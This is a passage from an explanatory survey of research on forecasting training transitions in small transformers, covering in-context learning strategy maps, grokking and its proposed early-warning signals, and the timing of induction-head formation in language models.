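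Pair inference estimates a chain's probabilities from the prompt alone, so its estimates are noisy. Pair retrieval needs only enough of the prompt to recognise the chain, and then uses an accurate stored table of its probabilities. This gives pair retrieval a lower training loss, but it takes longer to learn because the network has to store a table for every chain. Pair inference therefore appears first, and pair retrieval slowly replaces it.

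The training loss falls smoothly throughout, so this change is not obvious from the loss. Park and colleagues could still follow it using only sequences from the training chains. At each checkpoint, they modelled the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms and fitted the weights. The same weights then predicted the error on new chains, including its later rise.

This is useful for safety testing because it predicts behaviour in situations the tester has not tried. But it doesn't predict behaviour later in training, because the weights describe only one checkpoint and the researchers had to refit them for the next.

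### A formula with three fitted constants

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replaced these separate fits with a formula for the whole map. It studied transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws, the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, and sorting items into two classes. In each, the transformers' predictions moved between those of a memorising predictor, which uses only the training tasks, and those of a generalising predictor, which uses the distribution from which those tasks came.

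The formula treats training as a gradual accumulation of evidence for one predictor over the other:

η = γ *N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − log 2 × (*K*_M^β − *K*_G^β)

Here *N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. *K*_M and *K*_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The network's predictions are a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−η)) on the memorising predictor. The two weights are equal when η is zero, which marks the boundary on the map.

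Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by writing it as a computer program and measuring the smallest file they could compress its code and data into. The memorising predictor must include the whole list of tasks, so its file grows with task diversity. The remaining three quantities are constants that they fitted to the trained networks. The constant α describes how quickly the benefit of further training diminishes, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ scales the evidence from each step.

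Suppose that α is 0.5, γΔ*L* is 0.2 and the complexity term is 20. Then η = 0.2√*N* − 20. After 6,400 steps, η is −4 and the memorising predictor has a weight of 2%. The weight reaches 50% at 10,000 steps and 98% at 14,400. Now suppose that the number of tasks doubles, which raises the complexity term to 30 and reduces γΔ*L* to 0.15. The weight then reaches 50% at 40,000 steps, four times as many as before.

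This resembles the comparison of free energies in singular learning theory, where a simple solution prevails until the data justify a more complex one. In these experiments, the simple solution is the general one, because it doesn't need a list of the training tasks, so more training works against generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues had derived a similar expression from singular learning theory but could use it only qualitatively, because they could not estimate the complexity of the two predictors.

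Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then compared its predictions with those of networks at other combinations of task diversity and training steps. They repeated the comparison on 72 maps with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. Without using the networks' weights, the formula explained 97% of the variation in predictions on the regression task and agreed with the network on 92% of classifications. On the urn task, the rank correlation was 0.97.

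The formula also predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time before memorisation takes over, as in the example above. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and the diminishing benefit of training magnifies both effects. Measurements on the urn task followed this prediction except at the last two points, where memorisation slowed down more than expected. If the memorising predictor's advantage becomes tiny, the predicted time approaches infinity and the general solution persists however long training lasts.

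This is strong evidence that a map can predict behaviour under conditions not used to fit it. But like the exact calculations, the prediction required a known list of tasks and known candidate algorithms. The formula also applies only after an initial period of training, and Wurgaft and colleagues have used it only for prompts from training tasks. They expect it to extend to the four algorithms on Park and colleagues' map, but have not tried this.

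### Learning speed or capacity

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer on a fixed set of items, each with one of two labels. Every prompt showed 100 labelled items and then repeated one without its label, so the network could either remember the label from training or find it in the prompt. It switched from remembering to looking up when the training set contained about 10,000 items. They argue that this network generalises because of the relative speed at which it learns the two methods, rather than because it runs out of room to memorise.

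In this theory, two largely separate parts of the network learn these solutions. An attention head finds the matching item and copies its label, while the layers after it memorise labels. Training changes the attention head only to the extent that the network still makes errors, so if memorisation removes the errors first, the head never learns to copy. If the head learns first, memorisation slows sharply.

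The theory leads to a numerical prediction:

1. The time the attention head needs grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, because at first it spreads its attention over every item.
2. Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part on its own and found that the time it needs grows as the number of items to the power 0.7.
3. The threshold is where these two times are equal, so it should grow as the prompt length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

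In full transformers trained with prompts of different lengths, the measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the prompt length raises the threshold about 2.7 times. The memorising part could learn at least 50,000 items, far more than the threshold, so it had not run out of capacity.

The theory also explains why runs near the threshold can differ so much. The time the attention head needs to learn depends exponentially on its initial strength, so small random differences at the start determine which part learns first. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, changing only the seed. Most networks either learned to use the prompt fairly early or never did. Even if a map locates the threshold accurately, the outcome of a single run near it can remain uncertain.

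### Two thresholds on the same axis

Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations, at different numbers of chains. In their two-layer transformers, the induction head began to form at about 94 chains. The researchers trained 64 networks with exactly 94 chains, and these split into one group that soon learned pair inference and another that had not after 50,000 steps.

They then changed the learning speeds. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous state, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain that generated each sequence made memorisation easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. This experiment is the clearest evidence that learning speed sets the lower threshold, because slowing one circuit would not have moved the threshold if it depended only on capacity.

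A second threshold seems to lie near 7,000 chains. Between 94 and 7,000, networks found the general solution and later replaced it with memorisation. The delay before this switch grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of chains, so going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains makes it about four times longer. Above the threshold, the network should never memorise, because it cannot store and retrieve that many tables. No finite training run can confirm this directly, but Gibson and colleagues got a similar figure of about 5,000 by extrapolating the share of chains that networks memorised to zero.

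The accounts differ most clearly on what happens when training continues for a very long time:

| Account | What determines when a network generalises | Effect of very long training |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | A threshold in task diversity, with no specific mechanism | Above the threshold, the network keeps the general solution |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | The balance of loss and complexity | The network drifts towards memorising, sometimes extremely slowly |
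| Nguyen and Reddy | Which circuit learns first | The general solution fades if a penalty on large weights falls mainly on the attention head |
| Gibson and colleagues | Learning speed at about 94 chains | Memorisation takes over below about 7,000 chains but not above |

Wurgaft and colleagues challenge Raventós and colleagues, reporting that their own networks moved slowly towards the memorising predictor even at high task diversity. The longest runs by Raventós and colleagues showed no such movement above the task-diversity threshold, but a run of any length could end before a slow enough drift begins.

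Wurgaft and colleagues' account is harder to distinguish from that of Gibson and colleagues, because both predict that the delay before memorisation grows faster than the number of tasks. Gibson and colleagues predict that the delay becomes infinite at a particular number of chains, which depends on the network's capacity, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula it becomes infinite only when memorising no longer reduces the loss. A good test would be to train networks of different capacities on several thousand chains, for long enough to see memorisation begin.

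The accounts also differ on random seeds. Nguyen and Reddy's theory predicts a boundary where training with identical settings but different seeds can produce two different kinds of network. The formula cannot represent this because it gives only one result for each combination of task diversity and training steps.

### Skills that appear abruptly and skills that grow

Many of the changes on these maps are sharp, but some useful abilities develop gradually. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained four-layer transformers on sequences of up to 200 equations such as "kb = i". The letters stand for elements of small algebraic systems called groups. Their meanings change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to work out the rules from the equations in the prompt.

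The researchers wrote test questions that each required a particular skill and followed the network's scores during training. The skills appeared in this order:

1. The network learned where to place equals signs and commas, which produced the first sharp drop in loss.
2. It learned which letters belong to the same group.
3. It learned to copy the answer from an identical equation, then from one with the two letters on the left reversed. These skills also appeared abruptly.
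4. It gradually learned to recognise an identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. Over the same period, it learned to rule out answers that other equations had already excluded.
5. Last, it began to solve some questions that require combining several equations. The final network got about 60% of these right, compared with at least 97% for the other skills when the prompt contained 50 equations.

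The order was the same across seeds and training configurations, so someone who had watched one run could have predicted the order in the next. Recognising identities also had a precursor. Early in training, the network began to favour both letters in the question as answers, and so scored about 50% on identity questions. The score rose further when an attention head began to suppress the identity element, leaving the correct letter.

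A map that marked only sharp transitions would show copying but could miss the identity and elimination skills. How sharp a change looks also depends on the test. Overall accuracy on questions that the network couldn't answer by copying rose abruptly, even though two of the skills behind it improved gradually. Todd and colleagues did not vary model size in this analysis, so it shows the order in which skills appeared during training but not which skills a larger network would gain.

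### How the boundary moves with model size

In most of these experiments, larger networks needed more varied data before they generalised. Raventós and colleagues found that this threshold rose when they enlarged their small transformer but not when they widened their larger one, so it may stop rising once a network is big enough for the task.

Park and colleagues found a much larger shift. Making the network four times wider increased the number of chains needed for pair inference sixteenfold, from 64 to 1,024. If trained on 256 chains, the wider network would retrieve stored chains and do badly on new ones, whereas a forecaster with only the small network's map would expect it to infer the rule from the prompt.

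The direction of the shift depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Park and colleagues gave every network the same compute, so a network four times wider, with roughly sixteen times as many parameters, received only about a sixteenth as many training steps. When they instead trained every network for 10,000 steps, the larger networks appeared better at generalising, as Kirsch and colleagues had reported. Park and colleagues think the comparison at equal steps is misleading because larger networks learn more per step. Both comparisons matter to a forecaster, who needs to know how long a model will be trained as well as how large it will be.

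There may be a usable rule for how the boundaries move with model size, though the evidence is limited to hints. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β, the constant that sets the penalty on complexity, fell exponentially as they widened part of the network, which is consistent with wider networks' greater tendency to memorise. Gibson and colleagues studied a simplified version of the retrieval circuit. Its upper threshold grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain, until the vector was large enough to hold a whole table. Removing one layer from the part that decodes this vector lowered the threshold tenfold. Capacity therefore depends on particular components, and the total parameter count may be a poor guide to it.

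Nobody in these studies used such a rule to predict the map of a larger network before training it. Wurgaft and colleagues described the trend in β after they had trained networks of every width. A fairer test would be to fit the trend on narrow networks, calculate the boundary for a much wider one, and then train it.

Applying the method to language models would be harder still, because nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, a problem Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. Nguyen and Reddy add that more natural tasks may have no clear line between memorising and generalising. Without a measure of task diversity for text, a developer could not place a planned language model on any of these maps.

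## Grokking experiments and proposed early-warning signals

In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. This is the reverse of what happened in several of the in-context learning experiments, where long training made a network abandon a general solution and memorise instead. Researchers have worked out the mechanism behind grokking in unusual detail, and some have proposed signals meant to predict when the network will generalise.

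### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division on a 97-hour clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbol for 5 did not indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The researchers trained the network on a random share of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest.

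The best-known grokking curve comes from a network trained on half of a division table. The network answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get the unseen equations right. It showed similar delays on addition and the other operations it could learn when the training set was barely large enough for it to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together.

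The delay before a network generalises depends steeply on the amount of training data. One table listed the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. With 25–30% of this table used for training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the data from 30% to 25% of the table would make the median time five to eight times longer. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps even with 95% of the table. Perfect training accuracy with chance-level test accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will ever generalise.

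### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition on a 113-hour clock. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that it adds by rotation:

1. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and represents it by its sine and cosine. It does this for five values of *k*, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
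2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The correct answer scores 1 at each frequency, the highest possible value.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

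Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced it by 70%.

They then defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation. The two measures divide training into three periods:

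| Period | Passes through the data | Inside the network | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | The network stores the training sums and makes no use of the key frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink | High and flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

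The behavioural jump thus came at the end of a process that had lasted about 8,000 passes. Neither measure could have given a warning during the run, because both require the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues identified these in the finished network, and they can differ between seeds. The researchers acknowledge having no general way to predict when the jump will come. The measures also apply only to this task, and deriving them took a lot of manual work.

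### A map of four outcomes

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, charted the training settings that lead to grokking. They divided a network into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol, and a decoder, which turns the embeddings into an answer. The axes of their main charts are the decoder's learning rate and its weight decay, while the embeddings' learning rate stays fixed. They assigned each run to one of four regions:

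| Region | Over 90% on training data within 100,000 steps | Over 90% on unseen data within 100,000 steps | Gap under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

In small networks that learned addition or rearrangements, grokking occurred at training settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation. When the decoder's learning rate was high, the networks memorised the data if weight decay was weak and could not fit the training examples if it was strong. Liu and colleagues suggest that grokking results from badly tuned settings. In a transformer, they eliminated it by randomly switching off parts of the decoder during training.

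The regions are defined by accuracy and timing, so the map shows behaviour rather than internal structure. Its borders also depend on the cut-offs. For example, Power and colleagues' training run on division would count as memorisation here because it took far more than 100,000 steps to generalise.

The borders also change with the task. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) presents similar charts for networks that learned to calculate powers, *x*ʸ, in clock arithmetic, with clocks of 97 to 1,997 hours. On larger clocks, the memorisation region shrank and then disappeared, while the comprehension region grew. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate clock sizes. Neither set of charts has model size on an axis.

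Liu and colleagues also used a theory of the network's internal structure to calculate how much data generalisation requires. Suppose a network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will also answer 5 + 9 correctly, even if that sum was not in the training data. Each pair of training sums with the same answer pushes the embeddings towards such a match. With enough pairs, the only arrangement that satisfies them all is a line of evenly spaced points.

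One theory of grokking predicts that, when networks learn to add the numbers 0 to 9, the training data usually force them to arrange the numbers in a line once the data include about 40% of the possible sums. In experiments, the time networks took to form the line changed sharply at about the same point. Above that point, the theory correctly predicted that more data would shorten this time, but its estimates of the number of training steps were only roughly right.

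### Predicting ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network keeps changing after it answers every training example correctly. In their theory, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete within the network. The network can still lower its loss by making its correct answers more confident, which requires larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces more confidence for a given size of weights. Grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

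The memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, whereas the generalising circuit doesn't need to change. Suppose the generalising circuit needs weights of total size 40 to reach a certain confidence, and the memorising circuit needs 20 for every 1,000 examples. The memorising circuit is then more efficient below 2,000 examples, and the generalising circuit above. This crossing resembles the one in singular learning theory, but here both solutions fit the training data, and which one training favours depends on the size of the weights.

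Varma and colleagues used the crossing point to predict two behaviours that they believed nobody had reported. The first is ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the crossing point, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. The theory also implies that this loss should set in sharply as the subset shrinks, at a size that does not depend on the strength of weight decay.

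The experiments confirmed all of this. Networks that had perfectly learned addition modulo 113 fell to near-zero test accuracy when they continued training on a small enough subset of the data. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Ungrokking also occurred on other tasks.

The second behaviour is semi-grokking, in which a network trained near the crossing point makes a late jump to middling accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't guarantee it, since training might settle on one of the two circuits instead. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the crossing point. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and their main example settled at 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes before generalising fully.

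Among these experiments, ungrokking is the best example of a theory predicting new behaviour before anyone had looked for it. A forecaster would still need more than the theory provides. Varma and colleagues estimated the crossing point from trained networks rather than calculating it, and they cannot explain why the delay grows so steeply as data become scarce. Their account also depends on weight decay, yet the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits.

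### Alarms for a run in progress

Other researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on knowing the finished mechanism. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo et al., 2023) proposes using oscillations in the loss. Monitoring these would take little extra work because developers already record the loss. However, in most of the experiments by Varma and colleagues, networks grokked without oscillations, so an alarm based on them would have missed those runs. Those results also don't show how often the loss oscillates in networks that never generalise.

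Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a more elaborate signal, the commutator defect. A program takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and repeats the two steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, relative to the size of the steps. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference. A large defect means each step changes the direction of the next. Xu's alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

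Xu trained networks on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs with various learning rates and seeds, 12 grokked, 11 of them after an alarm. When the alarm came, 44% to 97% of the steps to grokking remained, or 53% to 97% when averaged by learning rate. On a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the alarm preceded grokking in at least 14 of 15 runs that grokked.

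Xu summarises the SCAN results with a fitted rule, in which *t* is the step at which the network groks:

lead time = 0.149 × *t*^1.18

This rule cannot hold in general. For runs that grok after about step 39,000, it gives a lead time longer than the run itself, which would put the alarm before the start of training. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, but the actual lead was 112,000.

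The rule's close fit to the data (R² = 0.99) is much less impressive than it looks, because lead time is *t* minus the step of the alarm, and every alarm came by step 3,000. In slow runs, lead time is therefore almost equal to *t*, so the two must rise together.

A forecaster would also have to use the rule backwards, because *t* is the unknown. An alarm at about step 2,180 is compatible with grokking at 10,000 or 22,000 steps. Two of Xu's runs with the same learning rate both raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The alarm may indicate that grokking is coming, but it does little to narrow down when.

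The alarm's reliability depends on whether it also goes off in runs that never grok. Xu trained six control networks without weight decay, none of which grokked, and counts this as zero false positives, but does not report whether the alarm went off in them. It might have, because in Xu's earlier work on clock arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise, though it also requires the defect to reach a fixed minimum, which it may not have done in those networks.

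There is better evidence that the defect plays some part in grokking. On SCAN, models grokked at about 8,500 steps when added noise increased the defect, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 steps in ordinary runs. Suppressing the part of the updates associated with the defect delayed or prevented grokking on every task. But increasing the defect made no difference on clock arithmetic.

### An entropy threshold

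*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly a network's internal representations vary across different directions. Just before its output layer, the paper's transformer represents each input with 128 numbers, so the representations can vary in up to 128 independent directions. Spectral entropy is 1 if they vary equally in all 128 directions and 0 if they vary in only one. Equal variation in only 16 directions gives log 16 / log 128, or about 0.57.

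In ten networks learning addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at the moment of grokking. Truong and colleagues treat 0.609 as a critical threshold and report that every network crossed it before generalising, but this doesn't fit their own measurements. Individual networks ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 at the grokking step, and since entropy declined steadily, those above 0.609 grokked before they reached the threshold. The reported average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, an entropy drop of more than 0.05 within a short window, which preceded grokking in all ten runs.

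They also fitted a formula for the remaining time:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before grokking. Truong and colleagues put the 95% range for a single run at roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. Their headline error of 4.1% is for forecasts made immediately before grokking, when predicting that it is about to happen would do as well. Forecasts for runs left out of the fit give a fairer indication. They came within 20% of the true grokking step an average of about 12,000 steps ahead. Even this may overstate the method's usefulness, because someone watching a new run would not know when the error had become that small.

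Truong and colleagues found a clear false alarm in a simpler network without attention. The network memorised addition modulo 41 and its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but it had not generalised after 80,000 steps. They conclude that falling entropy is not enough for grokking, and suggest that the network had concentrated its representations in directions unrelated to the rotation method.

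One experiment gave a more favourable result. Mixing each representation with a little of another to keep the entropy high delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average. In a version that also controlled the size of the weights, two of 30 networks never grokked, and neither crossed the threshold. Two networks are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, especially since the mixing was designed to keep entropy high.

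Most of Lakkapragada's clock-arithmetic networks never grokked, so runs that fail to grok are not hard to obtain. A useful test would apply a fixed alarm criterion to both these runs and successful ones, preferably with the same architecture and weight decay. If those settings differed, the alarm might only detect the difference, which the experimenter already knows.

### Grokking-like delays in language models

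Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They explain grokking mainly by the overall size of the weights, so the delay before a network generalises depends on how developers train it as well as on what it learns.

There is much less evidence from language-model pretraining. Truong and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that grokking-like changes occurred during pretraining, but not all at once. Barez and colleagues describe a related result from Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that attention circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, before its performance improved rapidly. As in the circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues observed, an internal change preceded the change in behaviour. But according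 to the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining.

One obstacle to applying these findings to language models is that grokking experiments rely on heavily repeated data. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 or so sums roughly 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. Training loss on text that is new to the model already measures generalisation, so a long gap between training and test performance has little room to develop. Rare facts that recur in the data may be an exception. Power and colleagues also found that the gap closed when networks had plenty of data, as did Nanda and colleagues.

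Weight decay is another difference. Xu says the SCAN and bracket experiments needed strong weight decay for networks to grok within a practical number of steps. Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and did not grok at all without some form of regularisation. Even if a language model contained the same two competing circuits, a delay measured under strong weight decay would be a poor guide to its timing.

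The arithmetic networks also learn a single task, which they can solve in two very different ways. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharpness of grokking to the lack of intermediate circuits between the two. They expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. In such a model, one circuit could replace another without a visible jump, and a single measurement of the whole network, such as spectral entropy, might not show which ability was about to change.

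## Predicting when induction heads form in language models

The formation of induction heads in language models is an internal transition regular enough for researchers to have fitted a formula to it. The formula gives the point in training at which the heads form, using only settings that a developer chooses beforehand. Lavie and colleagues derived from theory how much data the first half of this circuit requires, but only for a tiny network and random tokens. For real text, researchers have had to measure this amount.

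### A circuit that forms in a narrow window

After the tokens A B C A B, the induction head attends to the position that the previous-token head marked as following B, and predicts C. The circuit works for any tokens, even random ones, which makes it easy to detect. Researchers give the model a random sequence twice in a row. During the repeat, they record how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which is 1 for a perfect induction head. This score is the order parameter for the transition.

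Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Their in-context learning score compares the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Until about 2.5 billion training tokens, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens the difference had grown to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

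Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. Single-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, showed none of these changes. The models' predictions also changed as expected if they were copying earlier text. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

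To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. An attention head finds a token by its key, a list of numbers that describes the token. In the altered models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. This builds the previous-token step into the architecture, so induction needs only one layer. Single-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

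The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each model and did not remove heads from them. They acknowledge that some other change, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the rest of the improvement.

### A formula for the date

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) investigated what determines when induction heads form. They trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, and others had 125 or 350 million. Batch sizes ranged from 4 to 512 sequences, and context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens per sequence. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. The researchers added six publicly available Pythia models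 with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for a total of 35 usable runs.

They plotted the prefix-matching score over training and fitted three connected straight lines to it, for a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They dated the event to the point where the first two lines meet, so the date marks the start of the rise, when the heads are still weak.

The fitted formula is

*N* = *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

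where *N* is the number of training tokens at which the heads start to form, *B* is the batch size, *C* is the context length and *T* is e^13.26, or about 574,000. Dividing *N* by the *B* × *C* tokens in each step gives the number of steps. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the steps by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

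Differences in batch size and context length help to explain why research groups have reported induction heads forming at such different points in training. The heads started to form after about 21 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64, but needed about 430 million with a batch size of 512 and a context length of 1,024.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters and from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step (*B* × *C*), which the experimenter already knows and which varies about 4,000-fold between runs. Even a rule that heads always form after the same number of steps would give a high correlation. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula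 to 28 runs and used it to predict how many steps the heads would take to form in the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

Individual predictions can still be well off. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, the formula predicts about 1,800 steps, but three runs with different seeds averaged about 2,900. For a batch size of 128 and a context length of 1,024, it predicts about 1,300, but the average was 970. Seeds mattered less, with a typical spread of 2% to 16% depending on the settings, but the formula gives the same prediction for every seed.

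### The formula applied to Pythia

The Pythia models used a batch of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. Raising 1,024 to the power 0.63 gives about 79, and raising 2,048 to the power 0.38 gives about 18. Multiplying these two results together and then by 574,000 gives about 0.82 billion tokens, which Pythia reached at around step 390.

In Pythia's public checkpoints, the jump falls between steps 512 and 1,000, which is about 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens. The formula's date is therefore too early by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6.

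Part of this gap arises because the formula predicts when the rise begins, while comparing checkpoints shows when it is steepest. A rise that began at 0.8 billion tokens might still be hard to see at 1.1 billion. Choosing a different measurement does not close the gap. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to three other signs of induction, and for Pythia's settings the predictions fall between about 0.7 and 0.95 billion tokens, the latest being for accuracy in completing repeated sequences. The rest of the gap could be ordinary error, since the formula is off by a third elsewhere. There is no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so we cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

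Pythia is also not an independent test, because its six models were among the 35 runs used to fit the formula. Aoyama and colleagues made separate fits to six combinations of settings from their own small models. Those fits give about 0.7 billion tokens when extended to Pythia's settings, so a real forecast from the small models would have predicted that induction heads form even earlier.

### Why model size drops out

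Aoyama and colleagues first included model size in the formula, but its estimated exponent was almost exactly zero, with a 95% range from −0.13 to 0.13. Even at the ends of that range, making a model 100 times larger would change when induction heads form by a factor of only about 1.8. All the evidence for models above 350 million parameters comes from Pythia, whose sparse checkpoints could hide differences of up to a factor of two.

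Small and large models form induction heads at about the same point in training, whereas the task-diversity thresholds of Raventós and colleagues and of Park and colleagues moved when the researchers enlarged their networks. If this pattern holds, a developer can measure when the heads form in a small, cheap model and expect roughly the same timing in a large one trained with the same batch size and context length. But because the timing is similar at both sizes, it cannot explain why a large model has an ability that a small one lacks.

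Context length is more likely to cause problems for the formula. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time to form an induction head in a minimal copying task grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context would quadruple the time, whereas the formula for real text predicts fewer steps. Longer stretches of real text provide more tokens per step and more repetition to learn from, but they also give the head more places to search. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefits level off while the search keeps getting harder. Some of their long-context runs hinted at later formation, so the formula may fail for contexts much longer than those they tested.

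### How repetitive the text must be

Induction heads are useful only if text repeats itself. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, induction heads formed at almost the same point in training but were weaker. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, none formed.

Their second map shows whether induction heads form at all. One axis is how often tokens recur within a sequence, and the other is how reliably the same token follows them each time. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", two of the seven words repeat earlier ones, so the frequency is 29%. "Cat" follows "the" both times, but "cat" is followed first by "sat" and then by "ran", so the reliability is 50%.

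Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English, imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 small models. The fitted boundary is

*P*_B = 0.156 × *P*_A^−0.378

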